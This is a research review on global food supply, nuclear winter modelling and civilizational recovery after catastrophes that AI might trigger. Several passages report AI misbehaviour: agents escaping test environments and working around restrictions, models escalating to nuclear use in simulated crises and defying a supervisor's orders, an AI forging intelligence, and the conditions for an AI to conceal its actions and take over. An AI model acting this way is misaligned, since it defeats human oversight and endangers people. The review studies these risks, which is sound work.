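# Food supply and the recovery of civilization after a global catastrophe involving AI

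## The food system, the two kinds of catastrophe and what recovery means

A nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or a long worldwide power failure could spare most people at first and then starve many of them over the following months and years. Researchers study how much food survivors could still produce, whether it would reach them, and whether they could rebuild an industrial society. Artificial intelligence is a possible cause of some such catastrophes, because it could make nuclear war more likely or help someone disable power grids or design a new disease. The survivors' prospects therefore matter when deciding how to divide money and effort between preventing AI catastrophes and preparing to live through them.

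### The food supply today

Studies of catastrophes commonly assume that a person needs 2,100 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" of food labels) a day. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), a review of emergency food production, uses that figure to convert tonnes of grain into numbers of people. *Energetic closure of the spatially resolved global food system* (Kaye, MacDonald and colleagues, 2024) estimates from body size, age and activity that the average person burned more than that in 2015, 2,396 kcal a day. A body at rest uses about 1,400 kcal a day, so 2,100 covers a fairly inactive day but would fall short for anyone digging fields by hand.

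Farms grow far more than this. Kaye and colleagues put world crop production at 5,980 kcal per person per day, two and a half times what human bodies used. Cereals make up most of it. In December 2026, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast that the year's cereal harvest would reach 3 billion tonnes. At roughly 3,500 kcal per kilogram, the cereals alone would provide about 3,500 kcal a day for each of some 8.3 billion people.

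Much of the surplus never becomes food. In *We could feed 14.5 billion with today’s cropland. Why aren’t we?*, the ecologist Paul West and two colleagues at the climate nonprofit Project Drawdown report that of every 100 calories of crops grown, people eat 45 directly. Another 40 feed livestock, which yield 5 calories of meat, milk and eggs, and the last 15 go to biofuel and other nonfood products. The whole harvest could support the title's 14.5 billion people at 2,700 kcal a day each, the allowance in the group's earlier work; at 2,100 kcal, it could support more than 18 billion. Some food is also wasted. García Martínez and colleagues report that in 2022 the world lost 13 percent of its food before it reached consumers, while shops, restaurants and households threw away another 19 percent. Kaye and colleagues estimate that the food supply people draw on contains only about a fifth more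 energy than their bodies burn, so the larger margin is in the crops used for feed and fuel.

That margin is a kind of reserve, since in an emergency governments could redirect grain from feedlots and ethanol plants to people. The maize that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022 held about as many calories as 600 million people eat in a year. But the reserve is spread very unevenly across countries. People eat 84 percent of India's crop calories as food, which leaves little to redirect, compared with only 23 percent in the United States. Argentina grows enough to feed some 600 million people, 13 times its population, but meat and biofuel production reduces that to about 110 million. Most countries could draw on this reserve only through trade.

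A few exporters already dominate the food trade. A handful of crops, mainly maize, wheat, rice and soybeans, make up most of it, and about a sixth of the world's cereals are traded internationally. For coarse grains (maize, barley, sorghum and similar cereals), FAO counts eight major exporters: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. It expected them to end the 2025/26 season with stocks equal to 12.9 percent of what they use and export in a year, or about seven weeks' worth.

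Kaye and colleagues calculate that, without food imports, countries could meet 83 percent of the world's dietary energy needs with today's diets, and 93 percent if people ate whatever calories were available. Even at 93 percent, the shortfall equals the food of nearly 600 million people. The calculation also assumes normal harvests, which depend on fertilizer and fuel that many countries import. In its *Food Outlook* of November 2026, FAO (2026) expects world production of nitrogen fertilizer to fall this year, largely because of the closure of a single shipping lane, the Strait of Hormuz.

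People would live on stored food while they changed how they farm. In its November cereal brief, FAO (2026) forecasts that stocks at the close of the 2026/27 seasons will equal 32.4 percent of a year's use, or just under four months' worth. García Martínez and colleagues give a higher figure of about six months, which dates from 2014, and Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, cites a 2016 estimate of nine months. The estimates differ partly because FAO's ratio counts every use of grain, including feed and ethanol. FAO's figures imply a stock of roughly 970 million tonnes, which would last a little over six months if people ate all of it themselves at 2,100 kcal each a day. FAO also measures stocks at the end of the season, when they are low, so more grain would be available if a disaster struck soon after a large harvest.

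Early in 2026, FAO projected that the stock ratio for 2025/26 would be the highest since 2001. But some of the latest increase is wheat that has piled up in Russia and Ukraine because of export disruptions, so it isn't available to importers. Even nine months of food is a short supply for a nuclear winter, in which simulated temperatures are lowest two to three years after the war.

### Two kinds of catastrophe

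A sunlight-loss catastrophe, known in the literature as an "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" (ASRS), cuts sunlight and cools the Earth for years. Soot or sulfate particles rise into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash them out, and block sunlight, so temperature and rainfall drop. García Martínez and colleagues list three causes: a large volcanic eruption, the impact of a big asteroid or comet, and nuclear winter, which is the cooling and darkening caused by soot from burning cities if it reaches the stratosphere. In the most severe simulations, staple crop output falls by up to about 90 percent in the worst year. Power stations, factories and ports may keep working, at least in countries that the blast, ash or bombs did not hit.

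An infrastructure-loss catastrophe, also called "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" (GCIL), is a long failure of electricity and industry over much of the world. One possible cause is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the Earth that can disable grids and electronics. A solar storm could wreck transformers, coordinated cyberattacks could bring down grids and factories, and a deadly enough pandemic could kill the people who run the power stations or keep them at home. The weather does not change, but farmers lose fertilizer, pesticide, pumped water and diesel, which by one estimate would cut yields of the main staples by between a third and a half. The remaining harvest then has to reach cities without the usual trucks, mills and refrigeration.

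A remedy for one kind of catastrophe can be useless in the other. Greenhouses could keep crops warm under a dimmed sun, but building millions of them takes plastic film, sawn timber and steel, and García Martínez and colleagues name the world's limited capacity to extrude polymer as a bottleneck even with industry intact. Moving cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes and rapeseed toward the tropics takes seed shipments, plenty of fertilizer and farmers trained to grow them. Clearing forest for cropland takes heavy machinery. Making single-cell protein, an edible protein from microbes grown in tanks on feedstocks such as natural gas, takes a chemical industry. Most of this work would stop without electricity and fuel.

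Measures that work after a loss of machinery can also fail in a nuclear winter. A village that loses its tractors can go back to oxen, hand tools and manure, and plant its usual crops on more land. In a severe nuclear winter, much of the Northern Hemisphere would have no real growing season, and extra labor would not help. Eating the grain that now goes to animals, keeping cattle on grass and straw, and wasting less food would help in both cases, but people would still need a way to transport the grain.

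Researchers use the term "resilient foods" for foods that people could still produce in quantity when normal farming fails. According to García Martínez and colleagues, a method of producing them must be able to feed a significant share of the world's population, keep working under the shortages of a catastrophe, and grow fast enough to be ready before food stores run out. The last condition is hard to meet because stores would last only months, and how hard depends heavily on the catastrophe.

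A large nuclear war could cause both kinds of catastrophe at once. Explosions and electromagnetic pulses would cripple industry in the countries under attack, and soot would chill farmland in countries that had no part in the war. The cold can also add to the damage. Jehn describes a 2026 study of how deep the ground would freeze after a nuclear war, which found that frost would probably disrupt drinking-water supply across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Planners therefore cannot assume that foods that depend on working factories would be available where the war has struck, and the worst case may require ways of producing food that tolerate cold and don't need industry.

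### From shock to recovery

Recovery from a global catastrophe requires five steps, and the evidence has to cover all of them. People must produce enough food, the food must reach those who need it, enough people must survive, some working order must hold, and the survivors must then rebuild industry. The chance of recovery is the product of the chances of each step given the ones before it. Nobody has measured these chances, but if each were 80 percent, for illustration, the chance of completing all five steps would be about one in three.

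The multiplication simplifies real events. Each step can happen to a greater or lesser degree, and later steps can affect earlier ones. Hungry people may stop obeying governments, and without governments less food is transported. Recovery is also possible after a step fails, because people who lose their states can build new ones. Any estimate of the chance of recovery therefore has to add the chance of rebuilding after order has failed to the chance of rebuilding while it holds.

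Food production, the first step in the chain, has been studied most, but a convincing result about seaweed or greenhouses doesn't settle most of the later steps. Jehn reads the literature as showing that nothing in physics or current technology would stop humanity from producing enough food in a nuclear winter, and that the main obstacles are distribution, trade and coordination, which researchers have left "almost completely unexplored". The evidence on production comes from crop simulations and engineering estimates, and the evidence on distribution comes from trade models. The evidence on whether political order would survive comes from historical cases, none of them close to the scale in question. The literature on rebuilding industry consists mostly of arguments and expert guesses.

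Four outcomes are easy to confuse. Survival means only that people stay alive. Collapse is the loss of industry, long-distance trade and effective government across most of the world. Recovery is the return to an industrial society roughly as capable as today's, though some writers use the word for less, such as the resumption of farming, which is much easier. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a collapse with no recovery counts as one.

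A catastrophe's death toll does not determine whether it is existential in this sense. A war and famine that killed 90 percent of humanity would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave about 830 million people, roughly the world's population in the middle of the eighteenth century. If their descendants recovered, the catastrophe would not be existential. A catastrophe that nearly everyone survived for the first years could be existential if their descendants never regained industry. García Martínez and colleagues argue that resilient foods would lower existential risk as well as save lives, because fed populations could keep some centers of complex civilization going. The claim about saving lives follows fairly directly if the food arrives. The claim about existential risk also requires that hunger would otherwise bring collapse and that collapse might be permanent.

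Catastrophes involving AI also differ in whether AI systems work against the survivors afterward. In an AI-triggered catastrophe, AI causes or worsens a disaster, but no AI system then works against the survivors. One example would be a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI-assisted warning system. Its survivors would face cold, hunger and broken machines, and stored grain, seed and technical knowledge would help them just as they would after a volcanic eruption. In an AI takeover, AI systems hold power over people and can prevent recovery, so a grain reserve is of little use because they can seize it. A failed takeover that left the world in ruins would count as an AI-triggered catastrophe, because no AI system would still be working against the survivors. If most of the danger from AI lies in a successful takeover, food stores and recovery plans would help correspondingly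 less.

### Who does the research

Few people work on any of this. Climate scientists around Alan Robock at Rutgers University and Brian Toon at the University of Colorado produced much of the modern work on nuclear winter. Many later studies reuse the same model output, so a dozen papers on crops, fisheries and trade may rest on one set of climate runs. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory dispute how severe the cooling would be, but Jehn notes that outsiders cannot easily get the data and code to check the Los Alamos calculations. In New Zealand, the public-health researchers Nick Wilson and Matt Boyd study whether islands could feed themselves and keep functioning. Scholars of existential risk, many of them philosophers, study collapse and the long-term future.

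Most work on resilient foods comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded after writing, with Joshua Pearce, the 2014 book that started the field. ALLFED also seeks funds for the cause, so it gains when donors accept its evidence that food preparation would work. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* lists ALLFED as an affiliation for three of its four authors, and Jehn wrote his overview with extensive input from ALLFED's team. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they do make a check by an unconnected group more useful than another ALLFED paper. Such checks are scarce in so small a field.

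## Scenario studies: how AI could cause nuclear war or infrastructure failure

AI has never caused a nuclear war or a months-long blackout, so researchers have no past cases to study. Instead they write scenarios, question experts, run exercises with officials, and have language models (the systems behind chatbots) play the leaders of nuclear powers. This work can show that a chain of events is possible and where someone could interrupt it, but it gives very little idea of how likely the chain is.

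### Routes to nuclear war

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and philanthropy. They sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight kinds: weapons research, monitoring (including early warning of attack), decision support, war planning, communications, maintenance, force management, and force direction (passing on orders to use weapons or to stop). Militaries already use AI for some of these. The participants thought weapons research was among the less risky uses and that decision support could be extremely dangerous. These opinions come from a one-day discussion partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

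The most familiar route to war begins with a false alarm. The United States watches for missiles with infrared sensors and radar, and software already does much of the processing. AI could combine those signals with records of past launches and intelligence about whether an adversary's forces are on alert. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could also change how the system verifies a warning and presents it to officers. If the system classified a harmless event as an attack and the officers believed it, a president might order retaliation for an attack that had not happened. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball worries about automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment.

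Austin Long, a former strategic-stability official on the US Joint Staff, is less worried. In a paper for the February meeting, he judges that AI would add only modestly to the risk of false alarm in a warning system that is already semi-automated, partly because the long US record of observed launches provides plenty of training data. A country with a newer warning system and a shorter record would have less reason for confidence.

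AI advice could also cut the time leaders have to think. One panelist at the meeting argued that delay is useful in a nuclear crisis because diplomats and other human channels need time to calm things down. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports the same warning from speakers at a forum. Long describes how AI advice could be introduced in small steps. A US president now has a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then link them to databases, then have software predict what the president wants to know, and finally have it recommend a course of action. Each step looks reasonable but probably adds risk. AI could instead give the leader more time to deliberate by confirming or dismissing a warning sooner, provided that military procedures don't use the saved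 minutes to launch earlier.

A third route to nuclear war requires no error. Nuclear states deter attack by keeping some weapons where an enemy cannot find them, on submarines or mobile launchers. An AI system that pieced together enough sensor data might locate them. A country that expected to lose its hidden weapons would then feel pressure to use them first, and its rival might be tempted to strike before it did. Merely believing that the other side has such a system could create the same pressure. Kimball adds that autonomous conventional weapons might hit nuclear-related sites and provoke a nuclear reply. He counts an Indian attack on Pakistan in 2025 as a strike on such sites, though that conflict did not turn nuclear. Diplomacy offers less protection than it did, because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor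 (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

Finally, an AI system, or a person using one, might deceive the people who can order a launch, for example with forged intelligence or a faked message from an enemy commander. This route has the least evidence. Current models can produce convincing forgeries, but a forgery would have to remain convincing when checked against satellite data, radar and human sources during the crisis.

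Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet on the "human in the loop" lists the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, with similar statements from India and Pakistan, but none from North Korea or Israel. The American commitment is fairly broad. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). But SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds no shared definition of human control, and Kimball notes that there is no agreed way to hold states to it. At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on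 nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Even if the promise were kept perfectly, all four routes would remain open, because a human gives the order in each of them. The promise would rule out a machine that launches on its own, which the Soviet Union came close to building. Once someone had activated its Perimetr system and certain conditions held, the system would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long explains that Soviet leaders wanted assured retaliation but had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate. A ruler in the same position today might find an AI substitute attractive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear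 Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several research groups have tested how language models act in simulated nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

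The models played 21 games, and each model filled a leader's seat 14 times, including twice in the game against its own copy. Claude Sonnet 4 used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those 14 cases (86 percent), Gemini 3 Flash in 11 (79 percent) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (64 percent). All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating a lesser nuclear action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts and threats in 95 percent of games, but this figure does not measure weapons use.

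Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2's play. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game that would end at a fixed turn. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Threats did little to restrain opponents, which de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced.

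A much larger test gives far lower rates. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied the country in charge and the wording. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

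Part of the gap between 2 percent and 86 percent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2 percent chance on each of 16 independent turns would give a roughly 28 percent chance over a whole game. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in design and in the models tested. Payne's players faced an opponent that retaliated, a score to win and, in 12 games, a deadline. In the benchmark, models made only one choice from a list.

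Other experiments show how much the set-up matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine tested took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues found that the average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

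Older simulations had similar results to Payne's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes two of them. Rivera and colleagues found early escalation in every model they tested. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models and recorded some nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

None of these rates is a probability of nuclear war, because every game starts in a crisis and leaves the decision to a model, an arrangement that seven nuclear states have disavowed. Estimating the real-world probability would require knowing how often such crises arise, whether leaders consult a model in them, how its advice differs from that of human staff, and how often leaders follow it. Researchers have begun to study only the comparison with humans. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models acted more aggressively than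 national-security experts in a US–China crisis, but that game had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The experiments are relevant to the use of AI as an adviser. A staff officer who asked the same question twice could be advised to threaten a nuclear attack the first time and to show restraint the second. A deadline, which most real crises have, could also change the advice completely. These are good reasons to test any such system before a crisis, and to distrust a reassuring result from a test without time pressure.

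### Attacks on electricity and industry

An infrastructure-loss catastrophe would require a very widespread and very long outage. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists several precedents for deliberate attack, all of them local. In 2013, attackers with rifles disabled 17 transformers at a California substation, and repairs took about a month. A computer virus appears to have caused a power cut in Ukraine, and the Stuxnet worm destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. AI might let an attacker attempt such attacks in many places at once.

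The evidence that AI systems can break into computers grew much stronger in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding new ones was unclear. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents, models that act on their own through a computer, escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October Anthropic described unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and the company called the impact minimal.

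These incidents show that an AI agent can do harm outside its test environment without anyone intending it, but they fall far short of a worldwide outage that lasts for months. Different companies and governments run the world's grids on different equipment, and an attacker would have to bring most of them down at about the same time and keep them down. Engineers can restart a grid whose machines are intact, so a long outage requires physical damage to parts that are slow to replace, such as large transformers, which manufacturers build to order and can take months or even years to deliver. Denkenberger and colleagues only call a coordinated global attack "conceivable". The most direct way for AI to cause a very long outage may be through nuclear war, because high-altitude explosions could destroy grid equipment across part of a continent at once.

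In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute that often works for the military, describe an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, without knowing at first who was behind it. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that current capabilities would fall short, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents had already spread as widely as the scenario described. They prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a response plan written in advance.

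The exercise shows a link between the two kinds of catastrophe. If a president wrongly blamed China for an AI's attack on the grid, the retaliation could start the nuclear crisis described in the earlier routes. The exercise is not evidence that such an attack could succeed, because its designers assumed that it would.

People might also cause the outage themselves. Denkenberger and colleagues mention, in a single sentence, that governments could shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. Every major country would have to take part, including any that doubted the danger, and data centers with their own generators would keep running for a while. The shutdown could do enormous harm, because modern farming depends on industry. But switching off a working grid leaves its transformers undamaged, so the outage could end much sooner than one caused by sabotage, provided someone could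 establish that the AI was gone.

### Could AI kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. It sets aside whether an AI would want to. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

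They concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and some people would survive the nuclear winter.

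The team worried more about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of those it infected would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would avoid infection, so the AI would have to hunt them down. Isolation would not protect people from extreme warming. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet too hot for people. An AI would have to get them produced without inspectors noticing.

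Vermeer concludes that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI could cause extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the physical systems involved, could recruit human helpers and conceal its actions, and could keep itself running after society collapsed. The team does not rule out that someone could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, replied that the study uses the wrong threshold, since conquerors seldom kill everyone they wish to rule. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI that took power in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace, and nobody could stop it. The group also objected that a system much more capable than people might use methods other than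 the three the researchers thought of.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. RAND's calculations make a strong case that a single disaster, even a terrible one, would leave people alive, and the reply does not really dispute this for nuclear war. The reply is persuasive about what would follow a takeover, but it offers no evidence that a takeover is likely. Vermeer partly concedes the reply's point, since he includes his fourth requirement because an AI would have to keep acting against the survivors. He also considers only whether people would survive, which falls far short of recovery.

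### Which disasters leave survivors free to recover

A war that began with a false alarm, hurried advice or a government's fear that its hidden weapons were no longer safe would be an AI-triggered catastrophe, because the AI would have been a tool of one of the warring governments, with no aims of its own against the survivors. The same is true if people used AI to forge intelligence, wreck a grid or design a disease. A deliberate shutdown of the grid would also count if it succeeded.

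AI systems depend on electricity, spare parts and people who do repairs, so a rogue agent that used a cyberattack to bring down the world's industry before it could replace those things would soon disable itself. An AI with long-term aims would therefore have a reason to keep the grid running. A worldwide outage would more likely come from an agent that had miscalculated or was pursuing some narrow task. Survivors would be mostly free to rebuild, but copies of the agent might remain on the computers they needed to restart, and reconnecting those computers could bring down the grid again.

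Only an AI takeover would deny survivors the freedom to rebuild, however many of them were still alive.

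## Climate and crop simulations: how much food a nuclear war would destroy

Research on nuclear winter applies to a nuclear war started by an AI system's false alarm, because cities would burn the same way whatever started the war. Since nobody can test this research by experiment, scientists run a chain of models in which each uses the results of the one before, so an early error carries through to the end. They choose weapons and targets, then estimate how much material would burn, how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise. They simulate the weather under that soot and how crops would grow in it, then divide the remaining calories among people.

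The broadest review of this chain is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered in its defense law for 2021. The committee judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It ran no simulations of its own, did not predict the effects of any particular war, and did not cover radioactive fallout.

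### From warheads to soot

Modelers first choose a war scenario. The committee offered four baselines for future studies: 2,000 warheads between major powers, 400 between major powers, 150 between regional powers, and a single explosion. In each case it assumed that a country would fire about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their whole stockpiles, and many used tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today. The choice of targets also matters, because a strike on a missile silo on the plains would burn mostly grass. The committee therefore asked for new scenarios with a realistic mix of cities and other targets.

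Most recent studies of food skip this step and use one of six preset amounts of soot. Five represent wars between India and Pakistan that put 5, 16, 27, 37 or 47 Tg (million tonnes) of soot into the stratosphere, and the sixth represents a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 Tg there. The amount of soot is therefore an assumption in these studies, and their results can't be used to confirm it.

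To estimate how much soot a war would produce, researchers need to know how much material in a city can burn. In papers from 2007 and 2008, Brian Toon and colleagues assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material for each person in the developed world. They based this figure on the total wood, paper, plastic, asphalt and other materials in use, and assumed the same mix everywhere. In *COMBUST*, Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025) replace this average with a map of the United States in squares 250 meters across. They estimate the burnable materials in buildings from satellite data and the contents from floor area and use, then add cars, refineries and the fuel at almost 100,000 gas stations. Toon and Alan Robock helped make the map, so it comes partly from one side of the dispute over soot, but anyone can download the data and check it. The map covers only the United States, while most of the scenarios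 concern cities like Karachi and Mumbai, where people build with different materials and own fewer things.

Only some of the flammable material near a nuclear explosion will burn. The flash ignites materials kilometers away unless hills, buildings or haze block it. The blast wave then can blow out some of those flames, but it also starts new fires by breaking gas lines and electrical equipment. Researchers don't know how well a collapsed building burns compared with a standing one, or whether firefighters could help. If enough separate fires merge, they form a firestorm, in which hot air rises in one strong column and draws in wind from all sides. Where fuel is sparse, the fire is more likely to move across the ground in a line, as a grass fire does.

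Suppose a nuclear war sets fire to areas with 30 million people and 11 tonnes of burnable material per person, or 330 million tonnes of fuel in total. If all of it burns, 2 percent becomes soot, and four-fifths of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the result is a little over 5 Tg of stratospheric soot. If only a third of the fuel burns and only a tenth of the soot gets that high, the same war produces about 0.2 Tg, too little to harm crops noticeably. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the difference between a worldwide food crisis and a regional disaster can depend on two disputed fractions: how much of the fuel burns and how much of the soot reaches the stratosphere.

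The height the soot reaches matters because soot in the lower atmosphere is gone within weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so a plume that stops just below the stratosphere may still rise into it. Water that condenses in the plume releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher, but it also forms droplets that can wash the soot out. The National Academies committee calls this removal a major unknown, and it criticizes earlier studies for assuming the height at which the smoke begins.

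### The dispute over how cities burn

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated a regional exchange like the one behind the 5 Tg scenario. They modeled the explosion, the spread of fire through a built-up area and the rise of the smoke to try to calculate what others had assumed. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on climate was slight.

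Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated area, modeled on part of Atlanta, held far too little fuel to represent the crowded cities of India and Pakistan, so the lack of a firestorm was unsurprising. Reisner's team answered that Robock's group relied on assumptions that were too pessimistic. A year later, Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, varied the amount of fuel in their own simulations. Soot from sparse fuel stayed low and rained out, while soot from dense fuel reached the stratosphere and cooled the climate for several years.

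Wagman's result suggests that the two sides disagree more about how cities would burn than about how the atmosphere would respond. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) similarly concludes that most researchers accept that a large mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there. Estimates of how well modern cities burn vary so widely that some make nuclear winter impossible and others make it certain, according to Jehn's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

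Only two cities have been attacked with nuclear weapons. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the more powerful one dropped on Nagasaki did not. Both cities were built largely of wood. Modern cities contain more concrete and steel and follow stricter fire codes, but they also contain far more plastic, which gives off thick black smoke when it burns. The committee doubts that any past urban fire is a good guide.

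Ross, a historian, argues that scientists have split by employer. Those at universities and civilian government agencies have mostly found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly disputed it. The dispute matters because an attacker that starved itself by burning an enemy's cities would gain nothing from striking first. Robock and Toon call this "self-assured destruction". The split goes back to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of nuclear winter and Edward Teller of Livermore replied that the effects were too uncertain to predict. Later studies that decade moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that catastrophic cooling was possible.

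A motive to doubt a result isn't evidence that the doubt is wrong. The civilian scientists have commitments too, since many of them want fewer nuclear weapons. Wagman's team also fits the pattern badly, because it worked at a weapons laboratory and still got lasting cooling when there was enough fuel. A more useful complaint is that the Los Alamos calculations are difficult to check. Ross adds that the laboratories, which have much more money than the universities, do not work with civilian researchers on experiments both sides would accept.

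The Los Alamos result is a serious reason to doubt the 5 Tg figure for a war with a hundred or so small weapons, but it applies poorly to a war between the United States and Russia. Their warheads are at least several times more powerful, each would set fire to a much wider area, and there would be many more of them. A large war might still produce well under 150 Tg, especially if it resembled the committee's 2,000-warhead baseline and many of the targets lay outside cities. But the total would be close to zero only if nearly every city burned at a very low rate.

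The committee asked US agencies to organize a formal comparison in which several groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. It did not decide which existing results were right. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, would be responsible for much of the work on fires and scenarios. The comparison would help only if civilian scientists could see the data. A separate United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war expects to report in 2027.

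### Sunlight, temperature and rain

Once soot reaches the stratosphere, winds spread it around the world, no matter where the war took place. Sunlight at the surface falls almost at once, rainfall patterns change within about two weeks, and the land cools much faster than the ocean. When the sky is already very dark, more soot blocks little additional light, so 150 Tg of soot does less than thirty times the harm of 5 Tg.

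In simulations of the 5 Tg war, the Earth's average temperature falls by 1.8°C and rain and snow decrease by 8 percent for at least five years. Even a small drop in the average can shorten the growing season by weeks in Canada, Ukraine or northern China. The 150 Tg war causes much greater cooling. *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe* (McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses published climate simulations to calculate the weather that crops would experience where farmers grow traditional varieties. In the coldest year after that war, the growing season was 11.3°C colder than normal for maize and sorghum, 12.1°C for barley, and 13 to 14°C for rice. Robock and colleagues compared the cooling after a US–Russian war to the depth of the last ice age.

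The step from soot to cooling is probably the best supported in the chain. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues put 150 Tg of soot into two different climate models, and both produced a nuclear winter. But many later studies reuse the same few sets of climate model runs. McLaughlin's team and the researchers who estimated skin cancer after a nuclear war, for example, did no climate modeling of their own, so when such studies agree that the third year would be terrible, they are partly repeating one result.

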